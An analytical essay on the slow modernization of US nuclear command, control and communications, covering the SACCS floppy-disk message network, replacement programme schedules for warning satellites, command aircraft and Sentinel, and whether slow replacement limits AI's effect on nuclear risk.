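# Nuclear command, control and communications: slow modernization as a limit on the use of AI

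## What nuclear command, control and communications does, and the argument from its slow replacement

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures and equipment through which a government learns of a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States, the equipment includes infrared satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and in the air, and several kinds of radio link. Much of it is old, and the Department of Defense is now replacing many of the parts at once. NC3 still changes slowly, while AI improves from month to month. One could infer that AI will have little effect on the risk of nuclear war for a long time. Whether that follows depends on what NC3 does, which kinds of software count as AI, and what the inference assumes.

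Nobody designed American NC3 as a whole. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) repeats a common description of it as a "patchwork" that separate programmes built up over decades. The usual figure is 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) presents as something that "some estimate". An earlier edition gave "more than 200", and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) still uses that figure, so the number is best treated as approximate. The Space Force runs the warning satellites and radars, the Air Force flies one type of airborne command post, the Navy flies another aircraft that relays orders to submarines, and other commands and offices hold the rest. Most of the systems also serve conventional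 forces.

### From a warning to an order

Following one alarm through this equipment is the easiest way to see what it is for. The outline below mostly follows Peter Hays (2026), whose study for the Federation of American Scientists, *On the Precipice*, works through a hypothetical first strike on the United States.

Suppose an adversary fires intercontinental missiles across the Arctic. The American satellites that watch for launches, the Space-Based Infrared System, detect the heat of the rocket motors from very high orbits within minutes of liftoff. Once the motors burn out, the missiles coast without a bright plume, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere track them by sending out radio pulses and picking up the echoes.

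A network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the data so that officers do not have to trust either kind of sensor alone. It relies on dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might fool an infrared detector, but it returns no radar echo. Two false alarms shaped how the Pentagon applies the practice. A training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, and some American forces went to a higher state of alert. Both faults lay in the computers that handled the warning data, not in the sensors, which is relevant to proposals to add more software at that point.

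If the warning survives this check, the officers on duty call a conference. An early conference is for assessing the sensor data, a missile attack conference follows if the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and a final one is for overseeing the sending of orders. The 1979 alarm did not reach the missile attack conference. Secure lines connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. The participants follow a script because they have no time to improvise. Hays puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes if the missiles come from a nearby submarine.

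Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase with the war plans and communications equipment, and the president carries a card with codes that prove who is speaking. The president chooses an option that planners prepared beforehand, or a version of one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis.

The Pentagon's command center and Strategic Command then turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short, authenticated, encrypted order to the nuclear forces. They send it by several routes at once, so that it arrives even if an attack has destroyed or jammed all but one. They use ultra-high-frequency radio, satellites, and very-low-frequency radio from Navy aircraft that trail a long wire antenna. Very-low-frequency signals pass through seawater, so a submarine can receive an order without coming up and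 giving away its position.

Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers check the message they receive against sealed authentication codes. Two people must each confirm the message and act on it. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock, the permissive action link, which opens only with the right code. A bomber can turn back after takeoff, but a missile cannot be recalled after launch.

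The Pentagon sorts this work into five essential functions in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy:

- "detection, warning and attack characterization", which covers the satellites, the radars and the judgement of what they have picked up;
- "adaptive nuclear planning", the preparation and revision of the options from which a president would choose;
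- "decision-making conferencing", the calls that bring the president and advisers together;
- "receiving and executing Presidential orders", from the emergency action message to the crews;
- "enabling the management and direction of forces", which means knowing what condition the forces are in, keeping them ready and directing them, including after an attack has landed.

Unlike the other functions, planning mostly happens long before any alarm. Another official list, from the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, divides the same work into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Writers use both lists and sometimes call one by the other's name.

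Nuclear command, control and communications has to satisfy what specialists call the always/never requirement. As Cortino and Murphy state it, the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, in any conditions, and a nuclear weapon must never launch or detonate without that order or by accident. Meeting one half of the requirement can make the other harder to meet. A lock that stops a rogue crew can also jam and stop a loyal one. Extra checks on a warning make a mistaken launch less likely, but they take minutes that a president under real attack would not have. The Pentagon calls the resulting safety, security and control requirements nuclear surety, and they apply to both the weapons and the systems tied to them. The always/never requirement is hard for warning software to meet because the software must neither miss a real attack nor report one that isn't happening, and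 tuning it to avoid one error usually makes the other more frequent.

### Three things called AI

People who write about nuclear weapons use "AI" to mean at least three kinds of software, and a claim that is true of one kind can be false of another.

Fixed-rule automation is the oldest kind. Engineers specify in advance what the machine should do with each input. American warning systems have worked this way almost from the start. In the 1950s the Air Force's SAGE network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors towards bombers. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, designed in the same decade, filtered cluttered radar returns automatically because human operators could not do it unaided. The Defense Support Program satellites of the 1970s distinguished missile plumes from background heat by their infrared signature. Hays treats these satellites as a forerunner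 of today's pattern recognition, but he considers current machine learning vastly faster and broader in scope, and therefore harder to place safely.

In trained pattern recognition, engineers fit a model's many adjustable numbers to examples, such as images with and without a missile launcher, until its answers are right often enough, rather than writing a rule themselves. The best-known military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in a cluttered scene. Inspectors can read a fixed rule line by line but can learn little from reading a trained model, so confidence in the model has to come mostly from testing, and the tests are only as good as the examples. There are no real examples of a large nuclear attack, so engineers have to rely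 on simulations, exercises and test launches.

Language models, and the agents built on them, are the newest kind of AI and what most people now mean by the term. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text, after which it can summarize reports, answer questions or draft options. An agent is a language model that is allowed to take actions such as running programs, searching files and sending messages. Saltini and colleagues report that OpenAI has arranged for cleared researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, to test its reasoning models, and that Anthropic has worked with the government on a classified evaluation of one of its models in the nuclear domain. These laboratory projects do not place a language model on the path from sensor to president, but Saltini and colleagues think that they and similar signs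 make it highly likely that work to integrate advanced AI into NC3 has begun.

Any of the three can serve as decision support, meaning software that sorts information, forecasts or proposes options for a person who then decides. The breadth of the term often causes confusion. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. That could describe a better filter for radar data or a chatbot that briefs the president, and the two would carry very different risks.

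Fixed-rule automation entered NC3 some seventy years ago, so the argument that slow replacement limits the use of AI is only worth discussing if "AI" excludes such automation. From here on, the word refers to trained models and language models.

### The argument from slow replacement

Written out with its assumptions in view, the inference runs:

1. Governments replace NC3 equipment over decades.
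2. AI cannot enter NC3 until governments replace the equipment.
3. AI changes nuclear risk mainly by entering NC3.
4. Therefore, AI will not change nuclear risk much for decades.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers discussed below combines all three premises, and at least one would reject the result. Setting it out in full is still useful, because people tend to hold the premises separately and without fully stating them, and each premise needs different evidence.

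Two examples seem to support the claim that replacement takes decades. The infrared satellites that the United States began to deploy in 2011 took over from a 1970s design, and one Air Force message network ran on 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. But for slow replacement to limit the use of AI, the parts in which AI would matter must also be among the later ones replaced. A thirty-year programme may deliver a good deal in its first ten years, and the United States has already started.

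The claim that AI has to wait for new equipment rests on legacy systems, equipment still in use long after its technology left general use. Hays notes that the Pentagon built many NC3 components on analog technology and is only now moving them to digital. A trained model needs digital data, a processor to run on and some route for its output, and a sealed Cold War device may offer none of these. AI would also need certification, a formal finding, after tests and review, that a system may be used in nuclear operations. Still, the claim that AI cannot enter NC3 is a strong one. A more cautious proponent would say that AI will not enter in practice, or will not enter the parts that count. Those weaker claims are easier to defend but give less support to the conclusion.

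Another premise is that AI affects nuclear risk mainly through NC3. Nuclear risk here means the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon, whether on purpose, by mistake or without authority. Warnings, deliberations and orders all pass through NC3, so it is natural to look for the danger there, and public debate mostly has. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, describes how widespread this focus is, citing scores of research projects on whether AI models would choose nuclear war, funders from the Department of Energy to the Carnegie Corporation, and a Doomsday Clock that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set this year at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before. Even if it were certain that NC3 equipment will last until 2060 and that no AI will touch it before then, the conclusion would still fail if AI raised the risk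 in another way.

The argument concludes only that the use of AI will be delayed. Someone who accepts it can still think that AI will be very dangerous once the new equipment is in service.

The best-known general case for slow adoption comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate AI methods, such as a new kind of model, from applications, the products people build with them, and from adoption, when organizations change how they work. The three move at different speeds, and adoption can be slow even when methods advance quickly, so they expect the transformative economic and social effects of AI to be slow, "on the timescale of decades". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect adoption to lag furthest where errors are costly, because institutions, organizations and regulators set the pace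 there. According to Prospect, their examples include hospital tools for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which unusual road situations held back for years longer than their makers had expected.

*AI as Normal Technology* leaves military AI out of its scope. Using it to support the argument from slow replacement would therefore be a mistake, or at least an extrapolation, even though few fields have errors that could do as much harm. The essay offers a reason why cautious institutions adopt technology slowly, which would lend some support to the argument's second premise if nuclear commands behave like hospitals. It makes no claim about how long NC3 equipment lasts or where nuclear risk comes from. Its wider thesis is also disputed. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this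 makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Saltini and colleagues call most of today's American NC3 a Cold War relic and see its current modernization as a key opportunity to integrate AI throughout. They say China can deploy new technology rapidly because it has no Cold War hardware to retrofit. This is close to the second premise, but they treat modernization as an opportunity for AI, not a precondition, and they don't find the age of the equipment reassuring. Hays also discusses AI and new equipment together. He writes that the satellites the Space Force is developing to replace its hardened communications constellation will have an open design meant to accept AI later. He adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, so on his account new hardware would not be enough to bring AI in.

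The commentary in AI Frontiers comes closest to sharing the argument's reassuring tone. It expects no government to hand a launch decision to a machine, and says that even considering rebuilding a "three-generations-old" command architecture for that purpose would end an elected leader's career. It also quotes a study that finds AI "unlikely to have material impact on nuclear command and control". But its reasoning is mainly political. It argues that leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and treats the age of the equipment only as a further obstacle. It also contradicts the third premise, arguing that arms racing, misperception and faster weapons already let AI raise the odds that humans will start a nuclear war, even with no AI in the chain of command.

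## The 8-inch floppy disks and what their removal changed

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), the message network that used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019, is probably the best-known piece of old equipment in American NC3. The Air Force replaced only the disks that year. The 1970s computers that would carry a president's launch order stayed, and the replacement for the whole system is still unfinished. Programmers kept rewriting the software, as they had before, so SACCS fits the argument from slow replacement less well than it first appears to.

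### A network for short messages

SACCS links Strategic Command with the Air Force's nuclear units. Its primary nuclear function is to send and receive emergency action messages, according to *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It also carries reports on the condition of the forces. At the time of the GAO report, the system had 175 users in the commands for missiles, bombers, tankers, munitions sites and reconnaissance.

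The U.S. Air Force budget paper *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019) describes SACCS as the "primary non-survivable" means of handling these messages. "Non-survivable" means that planners do not count on it once nuclear weapons have started to land. The same orders also go out by other routes, so an adversary who disabled SACCS would not cut the president off from the forces.

SACCS became fully operational in January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*, but GAO dates its IBM Series/1 computers and its disks to the 1970s, so the Air Force must have re-equipped it at least once. The article's figure of more than 50 years of service for the disks can't be right if they only appeared in the 1970s. SACCS programs are written in assembly language, a low-level code that typically runs on only one make of computer.

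GAO puts the capacity of 8-inch disks in general, not the Air Force's own, at 80 kilobytes, or roughly forty pages of plain text. One modern flash drive can hold the contents of as many as 3.2 million such disks. But the orders that SACCS carries are short, so forty pages is enough for many of them, which may be part of the reason the disks stayed in use.

### What the disks did not do

Most people learned of the disks from television. In the *60 Minutes* report *Who's minding the nukes?* (CBS News, 2014), Lesley Stahl visited an underground launch control center in Wyoming, where a 23-year-old officer said she had never seen such a disk before joining the missile force. Stahl introduced the machine that used the disks as "one of the computers that would receive a launch order from the president".

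Other outlets soon made this sound more dramatic. Defense One's *Nuclear arsenal finds security in 8-inch floppy disks* (2014) said the disks could "be used to launch intercontinental ballistic missiles", and Slate's *Huge floppy disks and other old tech is common at Air Force* (2014) said crews used them "as part of launch commands". People also sometimes say the disks held the launch codes.

The broadcast itself contradicts both versions. Crews launch with three switches and a key, and they keep the key in a strongbox with two combination locks. They start a shift without the codes that enable the missiles and would have to receive them with an order. One control center also can't launch alone. SACCS would deliver the order, and the crew would act on it with other equipment. A SACCS computer might well store an incoming order that contained codes, but that is different from keeping a disk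 of launch codes in the control center beforehand.

### The swap of June 2019

In 2016, GAO reported that the Pentagon planned to replace the floppy disks with secure digital cards, the kind used in cameras, by the last quarter of fiscal year 2017 (July to September 2017). Under a separate plan, the Pentagon would replace all of SACCS by fiscal year 2020, for $60 million.

The new storage arrived in June 2019, almost two years late. Insinna reported the change that October in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* (2019), writing from Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where an Air Force squadron runs the network. The squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, described the new part only as a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution". An Air Force spokesman said it had greatly increased message storage capacity.

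The IBM computers stayed in service. The solid-state storage replaced the Series/1's floppy drive (Gallagher, 2019, *Air Force finally retires 8-inch floppies from missile launch control system*). The Pentagon had also planned new processors and terminals for 2017, but Insinna could not establish whether they arrived. Officers confirmed that the Air Force wanted a successor to SACCS but declined to discuss it.

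The U.S. Air Force's budget paper *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2015) announced the replacement as a new project for fiscal year 2016, with new message processors by late 2019 and new user equipment by late 2020. It warned that some of the old equipment was already beyond repair and that SACCS might stop working once the spares ran out. By February 2019, the Air Force had moved full operation to the last quarter of fiscal year 2023.

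That date has passed too. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a commercial site's summary of Air Force budget papers, covers the plans for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. It places the project in "technology maturation and risk reduction", a phase that the 2019 schedule had ending in the middle of 2019. The Air Force now plans to deliver the successor in increments through fiscal year 2030, which makes the five-year project about ten years late. The summary gives no date for full operation. The funding request fell from $24.7 million for fiscal year 2024 to $13.7 million for fiscal year 2025, according to HigherGov.

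### Three sizes of change

"Modernization" can mean a new disk drive or a new network, and AI depends on which.

In June 2019, the Air Force made a component swap. This kind of change replaces one part, such as a disk drive, and keeps the rest of the system. The new part has to do the old part's job through the old connections, and users may not notice any difference.

A system replacement covers a whole aircraft, satellite constellation, terminal or computer system that does one job. The 2015 plan for SACCS was for a system replacement, with new processors and user equipment doing the same work as before.

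An architecture change alters how the systems connect and which of them does what. The plan for SACCS has since grown to include such changes. By 2019 the Air Force intended to replace all the network's components with a Navy message system and remove the central message server at Offutt. According to HigherGov, it also wants to switch to the Internet Protocol, the addressing rules on which the internet runs, from time-division multiplexing, which gives each user of a line a fixed, recurring time slot. The successor must also connect to Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman missiles. The schedule slipped as the plan grew, which suggests but does not prove that the growth caused the delay.

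Fixed-rule automation needs none of these changes. Insinna found that young Air Force programmers at Offutt constantly update the SACCS software, mostly the parts that launch crews and other users see, and rewrite old code to make it easier to maintain. Programmers can therefore add new rules to very old machines, as long as the rules fit.

Engineers can often add trained pattern recognition to a system that already produces digital data by installing a computer to run the model and leaving the rest alone. They could not have run the model on the old SACCS equipment. A small model with a million adjustable numbers, at one byte each, would fill more than a dozen 80-kilobyte disks, and a language model with eight billion would fill 100,000. The new storage may have eased that limit, but the 1970s processor remains. Such a model would also have little to do in SACCS. It might predict which circuit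 board will fail next, but an order either passes authentication or fails, which requires no interpretation.

How much SACCS would have to change to use a language model depends on the model's job. A model that summarizes reports for a staff officer on a separate computer would require no change. A model that handled SACCS messages would require at least a system replacement, because the Series/1 could not run it. An agent that collected information from many systems and acted through them would require an architecture change, because it can do only what its connections allow. Old equipment therefore limits the agent most and the summarizer least. This is an inference from how the software works. The Air Force's published plans for the successor to SACCS do not include AI.

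### Whether age gives security

Officers have defended the old equipment as safer than anything new. Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the land-based missiles in 2014, told CBS that engineers had analyzed the whole network a few years earlier and found it extremely secure. He said the network was not on the internet and the engineers had advised keeping it that way "for right now". Rossi made the same case for SACCS in 2019: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is the number that computers on an Internet Protocol network use to find one another.

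The officers have a point, because a hacker abroad cannot simply connect to a machine with no route to the internet. Attack tools made for modern machines would not run on it either, so even an intruder who got in would have to write code for a computer that few programmers know.

Most of that protection, though, comes from isolation rather than age. The Air Force could keep a new network off the internet too, and even a 1970s computer would be exposed if it had an outside connection. The Washington Times (2019) reported that SACCS "is considered unhackable because it predates the creation of the internet", which gets the reason wrong. Age does add some obscurity, but that is weak protection against a foreign government with the time and money to study an old IBM machine.

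The Air Force's budget request also counts against the officers' claim. In 2019 the Air Force justified the successor partly by the need to keep SACCS secure against "modern/future threats", and listed fewer cybersecurity problems among the benefits of new equipment. GAO warned the same year that aging federal systems can become "more exposed to cybersecurity risks". That warning covers federal computers in general, many of them connected to the internet, so it applies only in part to an isolated network.

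Isolation does not protect SACCS from people with legitimate access. If no outside network carries new software into the system, somebody has to bring it in on a disk or a card. The programmers at Offutt presumably write their updates on modern computers, so an attacker who got into those computers could try to hide malicious code in an official update. No such attack on SACCS is publicly known.

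Ordinary breakdown looks like the more pressing danger. GAO found that replacement parts were hard to obtain because they were obsolete. Technicians on newer systems replace a failed circuit board, but the SACCS staff whom Insinna met repair it, sometimes spending hours at a microscope to replace a single copper wire. The Air Force employs civilians for this, some with more than ten years in the job, because airmen would need years of training to match them. Rossi called their expertise "very hard to replace". If they retire or the parts run out, SACCS could fail even without an attack. In 2010, a comparable technical fault elsewhere in the missile force stopped a squadron in Wyoming from monitoring the status of 50 missiles for almost an hour. Weinstein called that serious but not dangerous.

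New equipment should ease the shortage of parts and skills, but it also brings new weak points, mostly where it connects to old equipment. The 2019 plan included an adapter to link the new message processor with other message equipment. An adapter has to translate between formats that different people designed at different times, and translation errors commonly cause faults and security holes. The move to the Internet Protocol will also give SACCS the IP addresses that Rossi praised it for lacking. The network can still stay off the public internet, but it will run over Air Force and Defense Department networks, and the Air Force plans an operations center to monitor its security. Some of this exposure may already have begun, since Rossi told Insinna of recent improvements to "speed or connectivity" in the old system. The protection that the officers described will therefore weaken as the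 replacement proceeds, which matters more if AI makes cyberattacks easier.

### How far SACCS can stand for the rest

SACCS became famous because it was unusually old. GAO asked twelve federal agencies to name their three oldest systems, and the Pentagon named SACCS as one of its three, so it is not typical of NC3.

Planners use Compass, another Pentagon system on GAO's list, to prepare military operations both in advance and during a crisis. By the Pentagon's count it was 52 years old, only a year younger than SACCS. Yet it ran on Windows Server 2008, with programs in the modern language Java, and the Pentagon planned to move it to a newer database by the end of the year. GAO does not describe Compass as a nuclear system, but the example shows that a military command system can officially date from the 1960s and still run on fairly recent technology. It also shows that planning software,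 where AI might help, need not be as old as the message relay.

SACCS is good evidence for the argument's first premise, that governments take decades to replace NC3 equipment, though it is only one network. It is weak evidence for the second premise, that AI cannot enter NC3 until that equipment is replaced. There is no public sign that anybody has tried to put AI into SACCS, and a network that relays finished orders would be an odd place to start. Its software has also kept changing while the hardware stayed the same.

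Replacing the floppy disks does not show that AI could be added easily. Engineers can check a new storage device by confirming that it returns the same message that was stored on it. No test that simple exists for a trained model, so certifying one is much harder.

The wait for new equipment may also be shorter than the argument assumes. The Air Force plans to give much of the SACCS network modern computers and Internet Protocol links by 2030, about four years from now. But it has missed earlier dates, so there is good reason to expect this one to slip too.

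## How long US replacement programmes take

The argument from slow replacement starts from the premise that governments replace NC3 equipment over decades. This fits American aircraft and missiles well, since their generations are roughly 40 to 60 years apart. Recent generations of satellites are closer to 15 years apart, and software can change much more often. The premise also leaves out that most of the current US replacements are due between late 2026 and 2038, so anyone who judges the wait for new equipment by the age of the old will probably overestimate it.

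The claim that a system "takes thirty years to replace" can refer to different periods. The interval between generations runs from the year one system enters service to the year its successor does. Development time is shorter. It runs from the start of the new programme to what the Pentagon calls initial operational capability (here shortened to "first use"), when some units have the equipment and can operate and maintain it. Fielding then continues until every unit has it.

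GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives development times for 60 of the Pentagon's 75 largest weapon programmes. The 43 that have reached first use took 132 months on average, and the 17 that have not expect to take 149 on average. The weighted average is about 137 months, or just under eleven and a half years. The other 15 programmes have reported no date or keep it secret. Few of the 75 belong to NC3. The average also leaves out some of the most troubled programmes, because six are still working out new dates.

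### The programmes and their dates

Most of the dates in the table come from that assessment, from GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026), an audit of upgrades to a bomber that entered service in 1955, and from the Congressional Research Service. The earlier dates are those the programmes gave a year before, so the slips exclude any earlier delays. A dash means none of the three documents includes a date.

| Job | System in use, and since when | Replacement, and its start | Earlier date | Current date | Slip |
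|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning, geosynchronous orbit | SBIRS, 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR GEO, 2018 | First launch March 2026 | First launch October 2026 at the earliest | 7 months |
| Missile warning, polar orbit | SBIRS | Next-Gen OPIR Polar, 2018 | First launch September 2028 | First launch September 2028 | None |
| Ground system for the warning satellites | SBIRS ground system | FORGE | — | — | — |
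| Protected communications satellites | AEHF, 2010 | Evolved Strategic Satcom | — | — | — |
| Terminals at command posts | Older terminals | FAB-T | — | Nearly all in place by February 2024 | — |
| Satellite terminals on B-52 bombers | Older terminals | AEHF terminals, on hold from 2023 | — | First use late 2033, all aircraft mid-2037 | — |
| Low-frequency receivers on B-52 bombers | Older receivers | New receivers, in production since 2024 | — | First use mid-2027, full use mid-2030 | — |
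| Airborne command center | E-4B, 1970s | E-4C, contract April 2024 | — | — | — |
| Airborne relay to submarines | E-6B, 1989 | E-130J, contract December 2024 | — | Secret | About a year, for the production decision |
| Airborne command post | E-6B | Looking Glass-Next, no contract by December 2025 | — | E-6B life ends in fiscal 2038 | — |
| Land-based missiles and their control centers | Minuteman III, 1970 | Sentinel, 2020 | First launch from a silo March 2028 | April to June 2030 | 25 to 27 months |

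### Warning satellites

Hays recounts that the first Defense Support Program satellites were in orbit by 1970. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) began replacing them in 2011, and the successor to SBIRS is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR). Two of the new satellites will sit in geosynchronous orbit, matching the Earth's rotation, and two will pass over the Arctic.

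The first geosynchronous satellite was ready in January 2026, four months late. It then had to wait for a rocket because other launches had filled the schedule. GAO reports that it will launch no earlier than October 2026. The programme has no spare time in its schedule for either satellite. The company building the sensor payload is about $340 million over budget, which it blames on complex software and engineering problems. Tests of the flight software found so many faults that the company had its staff working around the clock, seven days a week.

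The polar programme plans to launch its first satellite in September 2028 and allows 18 months after that for tests and acceptance, so it expects first use in 2030. The second satellite should launch in September 2030 and complete the pair's capability in 2032. If the geosynchronous satellite also needed 18 months after launch, it would not be in use before April 2028.

The polar programme also shows that fast-track status does not guarantee quick delivery. It began in 2018 on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route the Pentagon created for projects it can finish within five years, and moved to the ordinary route in 2023. On current plans it will take 12 years to reach first use, slightly longer than the average for large weapon programmes.

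The satellites need a new ground system, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), to control them and process their data. In the past year the Space Force moved FORGE to the Pentagon's software pathway, which requires less paperwork and under which developers are expected to release working software in small, frequent steps. Frequent releases should suit a ground system better than a single delivery years away. But GAO's annual assessment does not cover the software pathway, so it no longer includes a schedule for FORGE.

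Planners do not expect Next-Gen OPIR to last as long as its predecessors. In 2024 Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force's head of space acquisition, called it a "bridge" to a larger number of satellites in low and medium orbits, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Space Force is already buying low-orbit tracking satellites in batches, and if it continues to do so, each batch can carry newer technology than the last. But all the batches are on the middle tier acquisition pathway, and 18 of the 40 programmes that entered that pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

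### Satellites in orbit, terminals still to come

Crews need a compatible terminal to use a communications satellite. The United States launched the first Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellite in August 2010 to replace an older constellation called Milstar. In February 2024, more than 13 years after that launch, General Cotton told Congress that the AEHF constellation was fully deployed and that the command posts had nearly all their new terminals from the Family of Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T) programme.

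Bombers will wait much longer for AEHF terminals. The Air Force wants to install them on all 76 of its B-52s, at an estimated $439 million, or about $5.8 million per aircraft. It put the work on hold in 2023, after officials found the design unacceptable and worried about how many aircraft the installation would take out of service. It now expects to start production in mid-2031. GAO puts first use at the end of 2033 and use across the whole fleet at mid-2037. On that schedule, the first B-52 crews will be able to use the constellation 23 years after its first satellite was launched, and the last crews after almost 27 years.

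The B-52 will get another nuclear link much sooner. Technicians began installing new low-frequency receivers in October 2025, using a model that other aircraft already carry. The Air Force plans first use in mid-2027 and full use in mid-2030. Crews can receive orders through them but cannot reply. The two radio projects together cost about $724 million, roughly 3.5 percent of the $21 billion the Air Force is spending on B-52 upgrades.

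The date of Milstar's replacement could therefore be 2010, 2024 or 2037, depending on whether one counts the first satellite, the command posts or the last bomber. The Space Force has meanwhile begun to develop Evolved Strategic Satcom, the constellation that will replace AEHF, and the Pentagon requested $1.3 billion for it for fiscal year 2026. GAO's assessment has no entry for the new constellation.

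### Command aircraft

The E-4B is a converted Boeing 747 from which the president and secretary of defense could command the forces if an attack destroyed the command centers on the ground. The Air Force received the first version in the 1970s. In April 2024 the Pentagon hired the Sierra Nevada Corporation to build the successor, the E-4C, and it requested $1.8 billion for the programme for fiscal year 2026. The annual assessment has no entry for this programme either, although it has one for the submarine relay aircraft, which is a smaller programme by one year's budget request.

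That aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and serves as a flying command post, known as Looking Glass, from which a crew can launch land-based missiles if the underground control centers cannot. The Navy received it as the E-6A in 1989, upgraded it to the E-6B in 1998 and is now extending its life to fiscal year 2038. The E-130J will take over only the relay to submarines, and a different aircraft will take over as the command post.

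Northrop Grumman has been developing the E-130J since December 2024. The programme has delayed its decision to start production by about a year, while engineers try to make existing communications equipment light enough for a smaller aircraft. The Navy keeps the number of aircraft and the date of first use secret. It told auditors that software will cost $689 million, or 3.03 percent of the total, which implies a total cost of nearly $23 billion. The programme office says it is on track to deliver an early basic version and then improve it in steps. GAO noted that the office had supplied no documents to support this, and that GAO's own analysis suggested otherwise.

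Looking Glass is the furthest from being replaced. In December 2025 the Air Force announced a meeting with companies about a successor, Looking Glass-Next, and Congress has withheld some Air Force money until it receives a plan for buying one. Even on the generous assumption that the programme started in December 2025, the new aircraft would reach first use in December 2036 if it took 132 months, the average for finished programmes, or in May 2038 if it took 149 months, the average expected for unfinished ones. The E-6B's extended life ends by September 2038, which would leave four to 21 months to spare, so a further extension would not be surprising.

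### Links to the land-based missiles

Minuteman III crews depend on several links with separate replacement schedules. SACCS sends them orders over land lines, and its successor is running about ten years late. Looking Glass can launch the missiles from the air. The underground launch control centers connect the missiles to the rest of the system, and the Air Force will replace both the centers and the missiles under the Sentinel programme.

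Development of the Sentinel missile began in September 2020. In January 2024, large cost increases triggered a review required by law. That July, the Pentagon let the programme continue but ordered a restructuring. Officials now aim to restart development in December 2026, more than six years after it first began, and to field the missile in the early 2030s. GAO cautions that nobody can tell whether the cost and schedule estimates are reliable until the restructuring is complete.

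The command equipment is in some ways further behind than the missile. Engineers are still designing the launch control center. The programme has written about 18 percent of its software, and the amount of code has hardly grown since late 2024 because the team went back to work out what the software has to do. Four of the 15 technologies the programme considers critical are mature.

A year ago, the first test flight was due in March 2028, from a silo. The Air Force has since decided to first fly five missiles from an above-ground pad, beginning in 2027, and has moved the first silo launch to between April and June 2030. This makes the programme's record harder to interpret, because the first flight is now earlier even though the silo launch has slipped by more than two years. The silo launch is a better test of command links, since a launch from a pad need not use the silo and control center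 that crews will operate.

### The interval between generations

Most of these replacements are unfinished, so several of the intervals below are estimates or still growing. The Congressional Research Service dates Milstar to the 1980s, when the military was developing it, but the first satellite launched in 1994.

| Job | Old system's first year | New system's first year | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|
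| Warning satellites | Defense Support Program, 1970 | SBIRS, 2011 | 41 |
| Warning satellites | SBIRS, 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR, late 2026 at the earliest | 15 or more |
| Protected communications satellites | Milstar, 1994 | AEHF, 2010 | 16 |
| Protected communications satellites | AEHF, 2010 | Evolved Strategic Satcom, not yet launched | More than 16 |
| Airborne command center | E-4A, 1970s | E-4C, not yet in service | About 50 so far |
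| Airborne relay to submarines | E-6A, 1989 | E-130J, between now and 2038 | 37 to 49 |
| Land-based missiles | Minuteman III, 1970 | Sentinel, early 2030s | Just over 60 |

Five of the seven rows have an end date or a usable estimate of one. With the latest date for the E-130J and 2032 for Sentinel, their intervals average (41 + 15 + 16 + 49 + 62) ÷ 5, or about 37 years. This average would be a poor guide to any particular system, because the two most recent satellite intervals are less than half as long and the missile interval is two thirds longer.

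The 41-year figure for warning satellites also needs a qualification. The Air Force kept launching improved Defense Support Program satellites after 1970, so those in use in 2011 were much newer than the programme. By contrast, the Air Force has overhauled individual aircraft and missiles for decades.

If an average programme takes about 11 years and the average interval between replacements is 37, the old system serves for some 26 years before anyone starts on its successor. Much of the age of NC3 equipment therefore comes from late starts, which faster engineering alone would not fix.

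### How far the dates slip

For four programmes in the first table, the slip since the last assessment or the one before can be measured: seven months for the geosynchronous warning satellites, none for the polar ones, about 12 for the E-130J and about 26 for Sentinel's silo launch. The average is (7 + 0 + 12 + 26) ÷ 4, or about 11 months. Four cases are too few to support a forecast, and they mix launches with a production decision and a test. Still, a programme that slips 11 months in one or two years of reporting is approaching its goal much more slowly than time is passing.

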